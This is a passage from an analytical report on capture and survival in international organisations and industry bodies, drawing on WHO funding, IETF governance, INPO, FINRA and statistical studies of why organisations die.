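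Earmarked funding can unbalance WHO's work even though nobody has broken a rule and the approved programme still looks balanced on paper. In 2024–25 WHO raised 96 percent of its base budget, which excludes polio and emergency operations. But according to WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results, some priorities and offices remained short of funds because so much of the money was earmarked. Partly for this reason, WHO spent only 85 percent of the approved base budget.

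The Gates Foundation, WHO's second-largest funder in recent years, gave it 640 grants worth $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* summarises a study that found almost 60 percent of the money was for polio. Less than 1 percent was for non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes, which cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide.

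It's debatable whether this is capture. WHO's members adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, so the foundation was paying for an official aim, though it changed the balance between that aim and others. The researchers also blame the member states, which for four decades failed to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs. A donor that distrusts the staff also has a good reason to earmark its money, since earmarking is one of the few controls on bureaucratic drift that don't need other members' votes.

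Members' dues covered 16 percent of WHO's approved programme budget in 2020–21 (WHO, 2025). In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. WHO (2025) announced the second increase of 20 percent in May 2025. Dues should cover 40 percent of a $4.2 billion base budget in 2026–27, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*.

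The rise from 16 to 40 percent exaggerates the change. Two increases of 20 percent raise dues by 44 percent, which would lift a 16 percent share to only about 23 percent. Most of the remaining difference arises because the 16 percent is a share of the whole programme budget, including polio and emergencies, while the 40 percent is a share of the base budget alone. WHO had also cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion.

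Donors have not changed their habits much. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that of $2.5 billion in pledges that WHO used for its programme budget, just 8 percent was fully flexible or earmarked only by theme.

Finding more donors can bring new conflicts of interest. WHO's supporters created the WHO Foundation in 2020 to broaden WHO's donor base. Academics and campaigners worried that the foundation would take money from companies whose products damage health (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025, *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*).

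### Seats, lent staff and private information

Some consortia openly sell influence through membership tiers. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares several funds hosted by the Linux Foundation, including the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after software for running large online services. Each of its platinum members, who pay the most, appoints one director. Gold members get one seat for every five members, and silver members one for every ten. Each of these two tiers can have at most three seats, so having more than thirty silver members adds no seats.

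The foundation's separate committee for technical decisions is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the board elects six of its eleven members and most directors owe their seats to membership fees. The newer Agentic AI Foundation goes further and gives silver members no board seat at all. Tiers are at least transparent, since the charter states the price of a seat, whereas a private call to the IMF's managing director leaves no public record. Large companies might also pay less if they got no say in return.

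Members can also gain influence by lending staff. In the mid-1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied on more than a hundred military officers whose own governments paid them. Most came from richer countries, because poorer ones couldn't afford to lend people. Developing countries objected that this gave the lenders control over planning, and in 1997 the General Assembly voted to phase the officers out. This ended the lenders' advantage, but the department struggled to replace the officers because members had not agreed to pay for enough new ones. In 2000 a UN review panel found that the department had 32 officers at headquarters to plan for and guide 27,000 troops.

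A member may not need votes or staff to bend the rules if the body depends on it for facts. The International Whaling Commission set catch limits using figures that whaling countries reported themselves. For decades the Soviet Union sent it false figures, reporting 2,710 humpback whales killed in the southern hemisphere after the Second World War when its fleets had killed more than 48,000. The commission's scientists were estimating whale numbers from invented data, so even honest decisions by the other members were wrong. Most of the illegal catch ended after 1972, when international observers began sailing with the fleets.

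### The threat to leave

A threat to leave works best when the member wants something specific and the others can still provide it. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that sets the terms for international mail. It objected to the low rates it received for delivering small packages from countries such as China. In September 2019, weeks before the deadline, the members agreed to let the United States set its own rates from July 2020, and it stayed.

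The United States carried out its threat to leave WHO, giving notice in January 2025 and departing on 22 January 2026, according to The Business Times' *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third* (2026). It had provided nearly a fifth of WHO's budget, but some programmes depended on it far more. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts the US share at about half of the money for tuberculosis and 75 percent of the money for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. Those programmes were vulnerable to its departure because the United States had earmarked money for them.

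When the United States joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its obligations for that fiscal year in full. It gave the notice but left owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). WHO had cut 1,241 posts by then. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he wanted an organisation that was no longer "a contractor to the biggest donors".

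A member that leaves also loses the influence it had from threatening to leave. The United States no longer has a vote in WHO's assembly, and the remaining members approved higher dues while it was withdrawing. China has promised an extra $500 million over five years, which helps WHO but could make it dependent on another large government.

### Open participation at the Internet Engineering Task Force

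The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including those for web traffic and encryption. It has no members, and it doesn't sell seats or reserve them for governments. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and everyone takes part as an individual. If openness alone could prevent capture, it should do so at the IETF.

IETF working groups decide by rough consensus. The chair asks for opinions, sometimes by having people in the room hum, and judges whether the group has properly considered every serious objection, even if it hasn't accepted them all. Pete Resnick explains in a 2014 IETF guide that a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus if the five have found a technical flaw that nobody has answered. This makes it less useful for a company to fill the room with employees, but it gives the chair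 a lot of discretion.

A nominating committee appoints most of the IETF's leaders. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random, for one-year terms, from volunteers who meet criteria such as having attended three of the last five meetings. Anyone can check the draw, because it uses a published formula and public numbers that nobody can predict, such as lottery results. No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer.

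Suppose 200 people volunteer and 40 of them work for one company. On average, a random draw gives that company two seats. It has nearly a one in three chance of getting three or more, but less than a 1 percent chance of a majority. The limit of two seats per company rules out both outcomes. A company can't spend money to get more than two seats, though it could gain influence if employees of its suppliers or allies also volunteered.

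Participants can also remove a leader early. If twenty people who qualify for the nominating committee petition for a recall, the IETF forms a recall committee by the same random method, and three quarters of that committee must vote for removal. Participants have hardly ever used this procedure. The possibility of recall may make leaders behave better, or the procedure may be too much trouble to use, and we can't tell which from its rare use alone.

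In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues examined how evenly influence is spread in practice by mapping who replied to whom in 2.1 million emails from 2000 to 2019. They ranked people by how often they lay on the shortest chain of replies between two others. From 2010 to 2019, the top 10 percent wrote between 32 and 42 percent of all drafts, depending on the year. Of the people who became working group chairs, 87.5 percent were in the top fifth on the mailing lists in the years just before they first took the role.

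Four makers of network equipment, Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper, also employed about 253 of the 915 people at the centre of the network of co-authors in 2015–19. Working groups were more likely to adopt drafts with a Cisco author, even after Khare and colleagues controlled for several measures of the authors' influence. This could be favouritism, but Cisco may also hire good engineers and give them time to write good drafts.

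The IETF is open to anyone, but people who have a salary and can spend years taking part have the most influence. This inequality would become capture only if companies used it to win decisions that the arguments didn't support. Bucknall and colleagues cite critics who see corporate capture in companies paying employees to attend "as individuals", and others who say the IETF's confrontational style drives non-profit groups away.

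Other findings suggest that influence became less concentrated. In 2000–04, removing the most influential 5 percent of people would have cut the main network of correspondents by more than half. By 2015–19, it would have taken the removal of about 15 percent. Later data are less encouraging, as *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) finds fewer individuals taking part and roughly stable inequality between organisations. In IETF Administration LLC's *IETF Community Survey 2023*, respondents rated the IETF as more open and fairer than other standards bodies, but people it had driven away were unlikely to answer.

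In 2016 a group representing large US banks asked the IETF to keep an older encryption method in its new web security standard, because the banks used it to inspect traffic on their own networks. The working group refused, since the method would also make it easier for others to read past traffic. A European standards body later published a version that did what the banks wanted. The IETF process withstood pressure from a wealthy industry, but the banks had arrived late and had few engineers in the working group, while browser makers and large web companies had many.

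### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry sets and polices its own rules. US electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident at any plant could close all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this shared risk.

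INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, who watch operators at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice. INPO gives the plant a private grade from 1 to 5, and chief executives learn how their plants compare at an annual meeting. Rees describes how painful it was for executives to get a poor grade in front of people whose opinion they valued. A poor grade can also raise a company's premiums at the industry's own insurer.

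Peer pressure has failed without outside help. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. The companies took INPO seriously partly because they knew the regulator could step in.

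The safety record improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but government rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and companies lose money whenever a reactor stops. Every US operator joined INPO, so we can't compare its members with similar American plants outside it.

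The chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve, but in the early years no independent body inspected them and the industry association did not expel offenders. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than comparable non-members, and possibly more slowly. A shared fear of disaster was evidently not enough by itself to make members cut emissions faster.

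INPO's critics object most to its secrecy. Its board consists largely of executives from the companies it grades, some of its staff are on loan from them, and the public never sees the grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep confidential the reports INPO gave it voluntarily. INPO argues that operators admit mistakes more freely in private, which is plausible, but secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether good grades predict safe plants. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the government's inspectors had missed years of warning signs.

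INPO also began under unusually favourable conditions. Most of its members were regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they could share their methods without losing customers to each other. Direct competitors would find that harder, and might use an inspection to learn a rival's secrets or delay its product.

### Brokers who regulate themselves under a government agency

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or ban people who break them. It took its present form in 2007, but the system dates from a 1938 law. Unlike INPO's, its power comes mainly from the law. A brokerage that deals with the public has to join, so expulsion usually puts it out of business.

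The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, supervises FINRA, which regulates brokerages. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officials for misconduct. On FINRA's board, directors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. Industry fees pay for FINRA, so far more inspections take place than Congress funds. Investment advisers have no equivalent body. The SEC's staff reported in 2011 that they had examined only 9 percent of registered advisers the year before, while brokerages received inspections much more often.

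More inspections do not guarantee better conduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the records FINRA publishes on individual brokers and advisers, and found that about 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of these found work in the industry within a year. People with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Critics can reasonably call this lenient, but they can make the case in such detail only because FINRA publishes the records. Nobody can do the same for INPO, whose grades are not public.

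FINRA has also missed major frauds. A review that its board commissioned found that at least five sources gave its staff credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, who was running a fraud worth about $7 billion. Staff hesitated partly because they doubted they had authority over the product he was selling. The SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA, also failed to act on early warnings about Stanford, so its oversight did not provide an independent check.

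Courts have started to ask how much public power a private body may hold. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm under its fast-track procedure before the SEC can review the decision. This protects firms from a regulator that their competitors help run, but it gives a dishonest firm more time to operate.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

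The evidence best supports outside inspection, provided that somebody can punish the violations inspectors find. Observers on whaling ships largely stopped a fraud that had gone on for decades, and the failure of Responsible Care in its early years suggests what happens without inspections or penalties. INPO's record also supports this, though less clearly. A consortium would therefore need an inspector that doesn't depend on members for its data, and a regulator, insurer or large customer that will act on a bad report.

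Publishing individual records also has some support, since it let researchers show that FINRA's penalties often fail to keep offenders out. But exposing a weakness doesn't fix it, and publication may make members less frank. A body could publish grades and penalties while keeping engineers' accounts of their own mistakes confidential.

A random draw with a limit per employer reliably keeps one company from filling a committee, but nobody has shown that leaders picked this way make better decisions. There is good evidence that earmarking distorts spending at WHO. Higher dues would give staff more freedom to correct this, but only if members pay them, and the largest contributor left without paying.

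Recall votes, outside majorities on boards and limits on how much one funder may give are plausible safeguards, but they are largely untested. Outside directors may depend on the staff or the industry for information. Limiting each funder's share reduces the damage when a funder withdraws, but it can also leave a new body short of money if only two or three members can afford to fund it.

If Stone is right, founders who blocked all informal influence would risk losing the member they most need. They could instead let any member suspend a decision in an emergency, for a fixed time, if it publicly gave its reasons, much as the GATT's escape clause let governments suspend a trade promise. A powerful member might still prefer to exert its influence privately, but the others would have a rule to hold it to.

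## What the records of dead and surviving organisations show

Each of the four accounts fits at least one organisation, so single cases can't settle which is right. Political scientists have therefore compiled lists of intergovernmental organisations going back to 1815 and compared those that ended with those that still exist.

### Which organisations end, and when

To get onto Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list, a body needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Of the 561 bodies on the list, 218 (39 percent) had ended by 2015. She could establish how nearly all of these ended:

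| How the body ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A new organisation replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It showed no activity for more than ten years | 48 |
| It merged with another body or joined one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

Excluding replacements and mergers, about 110 bodies, or one in five, ended with no formal successor. Only four ended because their treaty expired. Most founders set no end date, so drafters who want a sunset clause can infer little from that figure about the risk to bodies that have one.

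Many bodies ended in times of upheaval. The share of existing bodies that ended was 25 percent in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s. It fell to 5 percent in the 1980s and rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Young bodies are the most likely to end. The bodies that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within 20 years. Bodies that survive their first few decades often last much longer, and 11 of the 24 founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015.

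Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also compared the 47 bodies that existed on the eve of the First World War. Sixteen had ended by 1929, including nine of the 12 European regional bodies but only four of the 25 global ones. Both security bodies ended, but only two of the 19 technical ones did. The survivors had 14 members on average in 1914, and those that ended had seven. The Universal Postal Union, which the United States nearly left in 2019, was one of the survivors.

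The same pattern mostly holds over the full two centuries. Technical and scientific bodies were about half as likely as economic ones to end without a successor, while security bodies were nearly twice as likely. European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to end as global ones if replacements and mergers count as endings. If they don't, the gap is much smaller and could be due to chance. So governments seem to reorganise regional bodies often, but it is less clear that they abandon them more often than global ones.

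Bodies with more members also lasted longer, but this may be partly because successful bodies attract members. Bodies with open membership survived more often in the raw counts, but in the statistical model, which accounts for region and size, those with restricted membership had the lower risk of dying, so openness itself may not help.

### A survival study of 150 organisations

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested voting rules and flexibility clauses, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni had not done. They sampled 150 bodies from a list of 534, matching the list's mix of subjects and regions and making sure to include the most prominent ones, such as the UN and the IMF. Then they read the founding treaties.

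By 2014, 89 of the 150 organisations were still alive, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by new organisations, and 9 had been absorbed by existing ones. Debre and Dijkstra counted an organisation as dead if no other body had replaced or absorbed it and it either had fewer than three members, had held no full meeting for ten years, or had lost its secretariat.

The estimated median life is about 65 years. This is much longer than the 23-year average above because that average covers only bodies that have died, while the median also takes account of the years that living bodies have lasted so far.

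Their main tool was a Cox model, a standard method in medical research for comparing how long patients survive. The hazard of death is roughly the chance that a body dies in a given year, provided that it has lasted until then. A hazard ratio compares two groups. If small bodies have a 2 percent chance of dying in a year and large ones have a 1 percent chance, the hazard ratio for large bodies is 0.5. The model assumes that

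hazard at a given age = baseline hazard at that age × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

where each *x* is a feature of the body, each *b* is a coefficient that the researchers estimate, and *e* is about 2.718. For a feature that a body either has or lacks, the hazard ratio is *e* to the power of its coefficient. A coefficient of zero gives a ratio of 1, which means no difference, and a negative coefficient gives a ratio below 1.

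The clearest result was for staff size. Debre and Dijkstra called a body large if it had more than 50 permanent staff, since smaller secretariats mostly organise meetings and translate documents, while larger ones also help to make policy. In their model for 1945 to 2014, the coefficient for a large staff was −2.22, which means that large bodies had about a ninth of the hazard of small ones (*e* to the power of −2.22 is about 0.11).

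If a small body had a steady 2 percent chance of dying each year, it would have a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. A large body with 0.11 times that annual risk, or about 0.22 percent, would have a 90 percent chance. This is only an illustration, since real hazards change with age.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Debre and Dijkstra's standard error implies a 95 percent range of 0.02 to 0.59 for the hazard ratio, so the true reduction in hazard could be anywhere from about 40 to 98 percent. They estimated a weaker effect for the full period from 1815 to 2014, with a ratio of 0.23.

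A large staff did not protect a body from replacement. Bodies with stronger institutions, such as a way of settling disputes or enforcing decisions, were replaced at about a fifth of the rate of bodies with weaker ones. Bodies were more likely to be replaced when their members disagreed more, as measured by their votes in the UN General Assembly. Only 16 bodies in the sample had been replaced, so both findings rest on few cases.

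Debre and Dijkstra found that war between members, falling national income and the loss of a dominant power had no significant effect on whether an organisation died. Their main model starts in 1945, so it leaves out most of the wave of deaths in the 1930s and 1940s, which would otherwise be hard to reconcile with this finding.

### What they found about flexibility clauses

Debre and Dijkstra expected flexible bodies to live longer, for the reasons that Koremenos and others give, and were surprised to find no sign of it. They recorded whether each treaty had a withdrawal or escape clause, whether it had an amendment or sunset clause, and whether its mandate was imprecise, since a vague mandate gives members room to adapt. They also combined these with majority voting into a single flexibility score. Their coefficients and standard errors for 1945 to 2014 give these results:

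| Feature | Hazard ratio for death | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or escape clause | 1.40 | 0.50 to 3.9 |
| Amendment or sunset clause | 0.79 | 0.23 to 2.7 |
| Imprecise mandate | 0.36 | 0.12 to 1.1 |
| High flexibility score | 1.13 | 0.37 to 3.4 |
| More than 50 staff | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 |

Only the range for staff excludes 1, but the other ranges are too wide to rule out large effects. A high flexibility score might cut the hazard by 60 percent or more than triple it. The study had at most 36 deaths to learn from, and the model that tests each clause separately has 16 coefficients. The treaties also varied little in their clauses, because only about a quarter lacked an amendment clause or rules on withdrawal.

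Having a vague mandate came closest to a statistically significant effect. If the effect is real, bodies with vague mandates had about a third of the risk of dying at any given time that bodies with precise ones had, perhaps because they could move on to new work. Founders who fear drift might not want their organisation to survive that way.

A bigger problem is that a yes-or-no record of clauses is a poor measure of how flexible a body is. A treaty that two thirds of the members can amend counts the same as one whose amendments need the consent of every parliament. The IMF's charter has an amendment clause, but the United States can block its use. Debre and Dijkstra also put amendment and sunset clauses in one category, although one helps members change a body and the other can end it.

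An organisation may be flexible in ways its treaty doesn't mention. In Stone's account of the IMF, the leading state gets its exceptions through informal pressure. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that they studied only formal rules, and they recorded those rules as they stood when each body began.

The result also does not refute Koremenos's claim that states are less likely to break agreements that allow for uncertainty, because members can break an organisation's rules while keeping it going, and can comply with an agreement that has no organisation attached.

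### Majority voting over time

Majority voting was the one kind of flexibility with a significant effect, and the effect changed direction as bodies aged. When Debre and Dijkstra tested the flexibility clauses separately from staff size, the coefficient for majority voting was

4.96 − 1.93 × ln(age)

where ln is the natural logarithm and age is in years. This equals zero when ln(age) is 4.96 ÷ 1.93, or about 2.57, which corresponds to an age of 13. Debre and Dijkstra themselves put the turning point at roughly 10 years. The formula gives these hazard ratios for bodies with majority voting, compared with bodies that decide by consensus:

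| Age of the body | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.4 |
| 10 years | 1.7 |
| 13 years | 1.0 |
| 30 years | 0.20 |
| 50 years | 0.08 |

Organisations that use majority voting are therefore more likely to die early, but those that survive tend to last longer. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions need time to settle, after which majorities can prevent deadlock. Another possibility is that founders choose majority voting for riskier projects. The weakest of these would fail early and leave a sturdier group, even if the voting rule had no effect on survival.

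Of the 60 bodies in the sample with majority voting, 12 had died, at an average age of about 15 years. That is too few deaths to give exact ratios, especially at the extremes of the table. The pattern would fit a charter that starts with unanimity and moves to majority rule later, as the Antarctic Treaty did, but the pattern alone is too uncertain to justify recommending that order.

### Whether a large staff causes survival

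Staff probably help organisations survive. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency's officials campaigned for other governments to pay more, and it kept working. Debre and Dijkstra also credit the IMF's staff with finding it a new role after the 2008 financial crisis. But governments may give more staff to bodies they already intend to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra say they have established a relationship between staff and survival but not its cause.

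They also classified each body by staff size only once, mainly from the last year it appeared in a yearbook of international organisations. A body that was shutting down might already have lost most of its staff by then. The International Refugee Organization, for example, had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 but only 677 at the end of 1951, shortly before it closed. Debre and Dijkstra checked older editions of the yearbook and found that only two bodies in the sample had shrunk, while six had moved from small to large. If those editions are reliable, shrinkage explains little of the result.

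Missing records are a more serious weakness. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 bodies, and most of the other 50 had ended. When other literature described a body without suggesting it had a large staff, they classified it as small. When they had no information, they left the entry blank.

Thin records could make having staff look protective even if it had no effect. In a hypothetical sample, 12 of 60 large bodies and 12 of 60 small ones have died. If a researcher classifies six of the dead large bodies as small because their records are so thin, the large group appears to have six deaths among 54 bodies, or 11 percent, and the small group 18 among 66, or 27 percent. Nobody knows how many such mistakes the real data contain, but they would tend to exaggerate the benefit of staff.

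The result also depends on very few deaths among large bodies. Only four such bodies in the sample died: the League of Nations, the commission that oversaw the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation COMECON, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The Rhineland commission ended before 1945, so at most three can have contributed to the coefficient of −2.22. Reclassifying a few obscure bodies could change that estimate noticeably.

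Later work gives the staff account some support that doesn't depend on this coding. Debre and Dijkstra's study was part of an EU-funded project that also included about 140 interviews with policymakers. CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, a summary of the project up to July 2024, reports that well-staffed organisations responded better to the COVID-19 pandemic than understaffed ones. It adds that staff need good leadership, a clear structure and allies outside the organisation. The project still had little evidence that flexibility helps bodies survive.

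### Large organisations that died

In a later paper, Dijkstra and Debre counted an organisation as major if it had at least half of the world's states as members, strong institutions such as a court, or at least 50 staff. In the standard dataset, 10 percent of major organisations had died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. None of the 11 organisations that met all three conditions had died.

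Dijkstra and Debre checked individual cases and listed 21 major bodies that had died. Six of these gave way to the more ambitious organisations that governments set up after the Second World War. Three, including COMECON and the Warsaw Pact, declined along with the power that backed them. Others lost out to a rival body, completed their task or suffered from mismanagement. Some entries are doubtful, including Intelsat, whose satellites went to a private company, and a commission on pollution in the river Moselle, which they note still has a working secretariat in Germany.

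The League of Nations is one of two closely studied cases that show why staff could not save every large body. By mid-1940 the League had already cut its staff heavily, and the war had isolated its Geneva headquarters. The Soviet Union, which the League had expelled in 1939, was hostile to it, and the United States had never joined. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the UN, League officials at first had no assigned seats.

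The International Refugee Organization had many more staff and had performed reasonably well. But the United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted it closed, and its main assets, refugee camps in Europe, were becoming less useful. Its closure fits the power account better than the staff account. A large staff may be able to find new work for a body that its main funder tolerates, but is less likely to succeed if the funder wants the body closed.

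When a body ends, its work often survives intact. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traced what happened to 26 major bodies that had ended, this time including those that governments had replaced or absorbed. The study gave each body up to three points for continuity in its functions, structure and legal documents, and up to three for property, staff and a full transfer of assets.

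Nine of the 26 organisations continued almost completely in other institutions, 12 continued in part, and governments dismantled only five entirely. Partial continuation could be untidy, as it was for the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome. The institute stopped working around 1939, and Fascist Italy's role in it made it an awkward predecessor. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) took over similar functions and the institute's library, but not its staff. When the FAO moved from Washington to Rome in 1951, two thirds of its employees refused to go.

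At least four of the five dismantled bodies had relied heavily on one dominant member. This is a small sample, but it suggests that members who want the work to continue should worry about depending on a single backer, however long the organisation might last.

Researchers often disagree about which bodies had successors. Dijkstra and colleagues found that two leading datasets differed on about a fifth of the organisations that had ended. One recorded the League of Nations as replaced and the other as dead, although the UN took over its buildings and 200 of its officials. Because the datasets contain so few deaths, a handful of such choices can affect the results.

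### When members leave

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) compared announced withdrawals with later deaths in 532 bodies from 1909 to 2014. Only 7 percent of the deaths came after a withdrawal, although losing a strong member should be dangerous if power decides whether a body survives. In about 40 percent of cases, the state that left later returned.

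The data showed no significant link between a state's ordinary withdrawal and the organisation's death in the following year. The estimated hazard ratio was about 1.6, with a range from 0.4 to 6.3, so a substantial increase in risk remains possible. The number of states leaving made no significant difference either. War mattered more in these data, with the hazard of death about nine times higher during the First World War.

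Organisations that lost a founding member had a higher risk of dying, with a hazard ratio of about 5.3 (range 1.4 to 20). Founders may take leadership and legitimacy with them, but they may also leave because a body is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 by not signing its new agreement. New technology had reduced demand for tin, and by 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price. It died in 1990, but it would probably have failed even if both countries had stayed.

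Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that withdrawal by economically powerful members is associated with survival, with a coefficient of about −37. That implies a hazard ratio of practically zero, which no real protective effect could produce. Such a coefficient usually means that no body in the group died during the period tested, here the year after the announcement. The cases themselves are more informative. Powerful members left 51 bodies, and five of these eventually died.

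Some bodies adapted to the loss of a major member. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, which then lost a quarter of its budget. The organisation cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The International Bauxite Association did not survive. Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced its withdrawal in 1991, and the remaining members later dissolved the association. Other governments can often replace a departing member's money, but a producers' group is of little use without the largest producer.

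These cases weaken the claim that a body can't outlive its strongest member, though they don't show that it can do as much work after that member leaves. WHO, for example, has survived the American departure, but with fewer staff.

### Why national constitutions look different

Research on national constitutions gives more support to adaptable rules. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, argues that constitutions tend to last longer if they are flexible and detailed, and if much of the population has a say in making them and in political life. The Cline Center's summary of the book says that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years.

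*Norway's Enduring Constitution*, from the Comparative Constitutions Project, reports that constitutions last longer where courts can review laws and the threshold for amendment is relatively low. Courts matter because they can reinterpret a text that politicians have not managed to amend. Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and politicians have amended it 316 times, in 67 different years, according to the news site The Local. The US constitution is older but very hard to amend, so easy amendment is not essential.

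These findings don't directly contradict Debre and Dijkstra's, because the constitutional researchers looked at how hard amendment is, while Debre and Dijkstra recorded whether an amendment or sunset clause exists. A charter can have an amendment clause and still be hard to amend. If ease of amendment is what matters, a study of clauses alone would probably miss it.

Countries are also harder to leave than international bodies. A region usually can't secede by giving a year's notice, so people who dislike a constitution must change it, put up with it or overthrow it. Dissatisfied members of an international body can leave, ignore it or set up another one. Easy amendment may therefore matter more where leaving is difficult. Precision may also affect survival differently, since detailed constitutions seem to last longer, while the evidence on international bodies, though uncertain, favours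 vague mandates.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here as well. Constitutions that last longer have more time to be amended, and a stable country may find it easier both to agree on changes and to keep its constitution. The earlier paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. A fair test would compare countries that faced similar crises but differed in how easily their constitutions could be amended.

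### What data would settle the disagreement

Better staff records would help most. Researchers would need to collect each body's yearly staff numbers since its founding from budgets and archives, with particular effort spent on bodies that died. They could then test whether a body's staff size predicts its survival ten years later, so that they don't mistake job cuts shortly before a body's death for a cause of it.

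Separating the effect of staff from that of backing would also require each year's budget and the share that the largest funder paid. The most useful cases would be those where staff numbers changed for reasons unrelated to a body's prospects, such as a hiring freeze across many organisations. If bodies that lost more staff in the freeze died sooner than others with similar backing, that would support the staff account. If backing predicted survival equally well whatever the staff size, that would support the power account.

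To measure flexibility, researchers should record how many votes and ratifications an amendment needs, how often members have tried to pass one, and how long the successful ones took. Urgent amendments that narrowly passed or failed would be especially informative, because the bodies on either side of the threshold would otherwise be similar. A difference in their later survival would therefore be better evidence that being able to change helps. Extending this work from 150 bodies to all 534 in the standard dataset would raise the number of deaths in the sample from 36 to about 140.

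Survival is also a crude measure, because a body that meets once every nine years counts as surviving. Researchers would need to track decisions, inspections or services as well.

None of these datasets covers bodies whose members are companies or research institutes, so ATLAS and INPO would not qualify. Researchers could build a list of industry consortia from company registers and old membership lists, but short-lived consortia leave few records, so the list would contain mostly survivors unless researchers searched hard for the failures.

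## Bodies that survive but stop deciding

In the survival studies, a body can count as alive if it keeps an office and holds one full meeting in ten years. Julia Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, applied a stricter test to 70 international organisations whose aims included free trade among their members. For each year from 1948 to 2013, she checked whether each organisation met and whether trade among its members reached the expected level.

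### Living, dead and zombie organisations

To estimate how much the members should trade, Gray used a gravity model. This standard equation in economics predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. If the members traded less than predicted, she assumed that political barriers remained. She then sorted the organisations:

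- Living organisations held at least one meeting that year, and their members traded at least as much as predicted.
- Zombies were still active, but their members traded less than predicted.
- Dead organisations were missing from the standard yearbook of international organisations or listed there as inactive, however much their members traded.

About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. These shares appear to count each organisation once per year, since a body can move between groups. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group, became a zombie in 1994 when its leaders stopped meeting, but Gray classed it as alive again in 2013.

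After Gray accounted for other features, an organisation's age was not significantly linked to the group it fell into, so long life was not a sign of success among these organisations.

The autonomy and quality of the staff did matter. Gray took her measure of autonomy from an existing scale that runs from 0, for a body with no institutions of its own, to 5, for one whose institutions make the main decisions. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in the city where the organisation has its headquarters. She reasoned that good officials can choose between employers and avoid unpleasant or dangerous cities. Autonomy best distinguished dead organisations from living ones, but location was more reliable for telling zombies from living ones.

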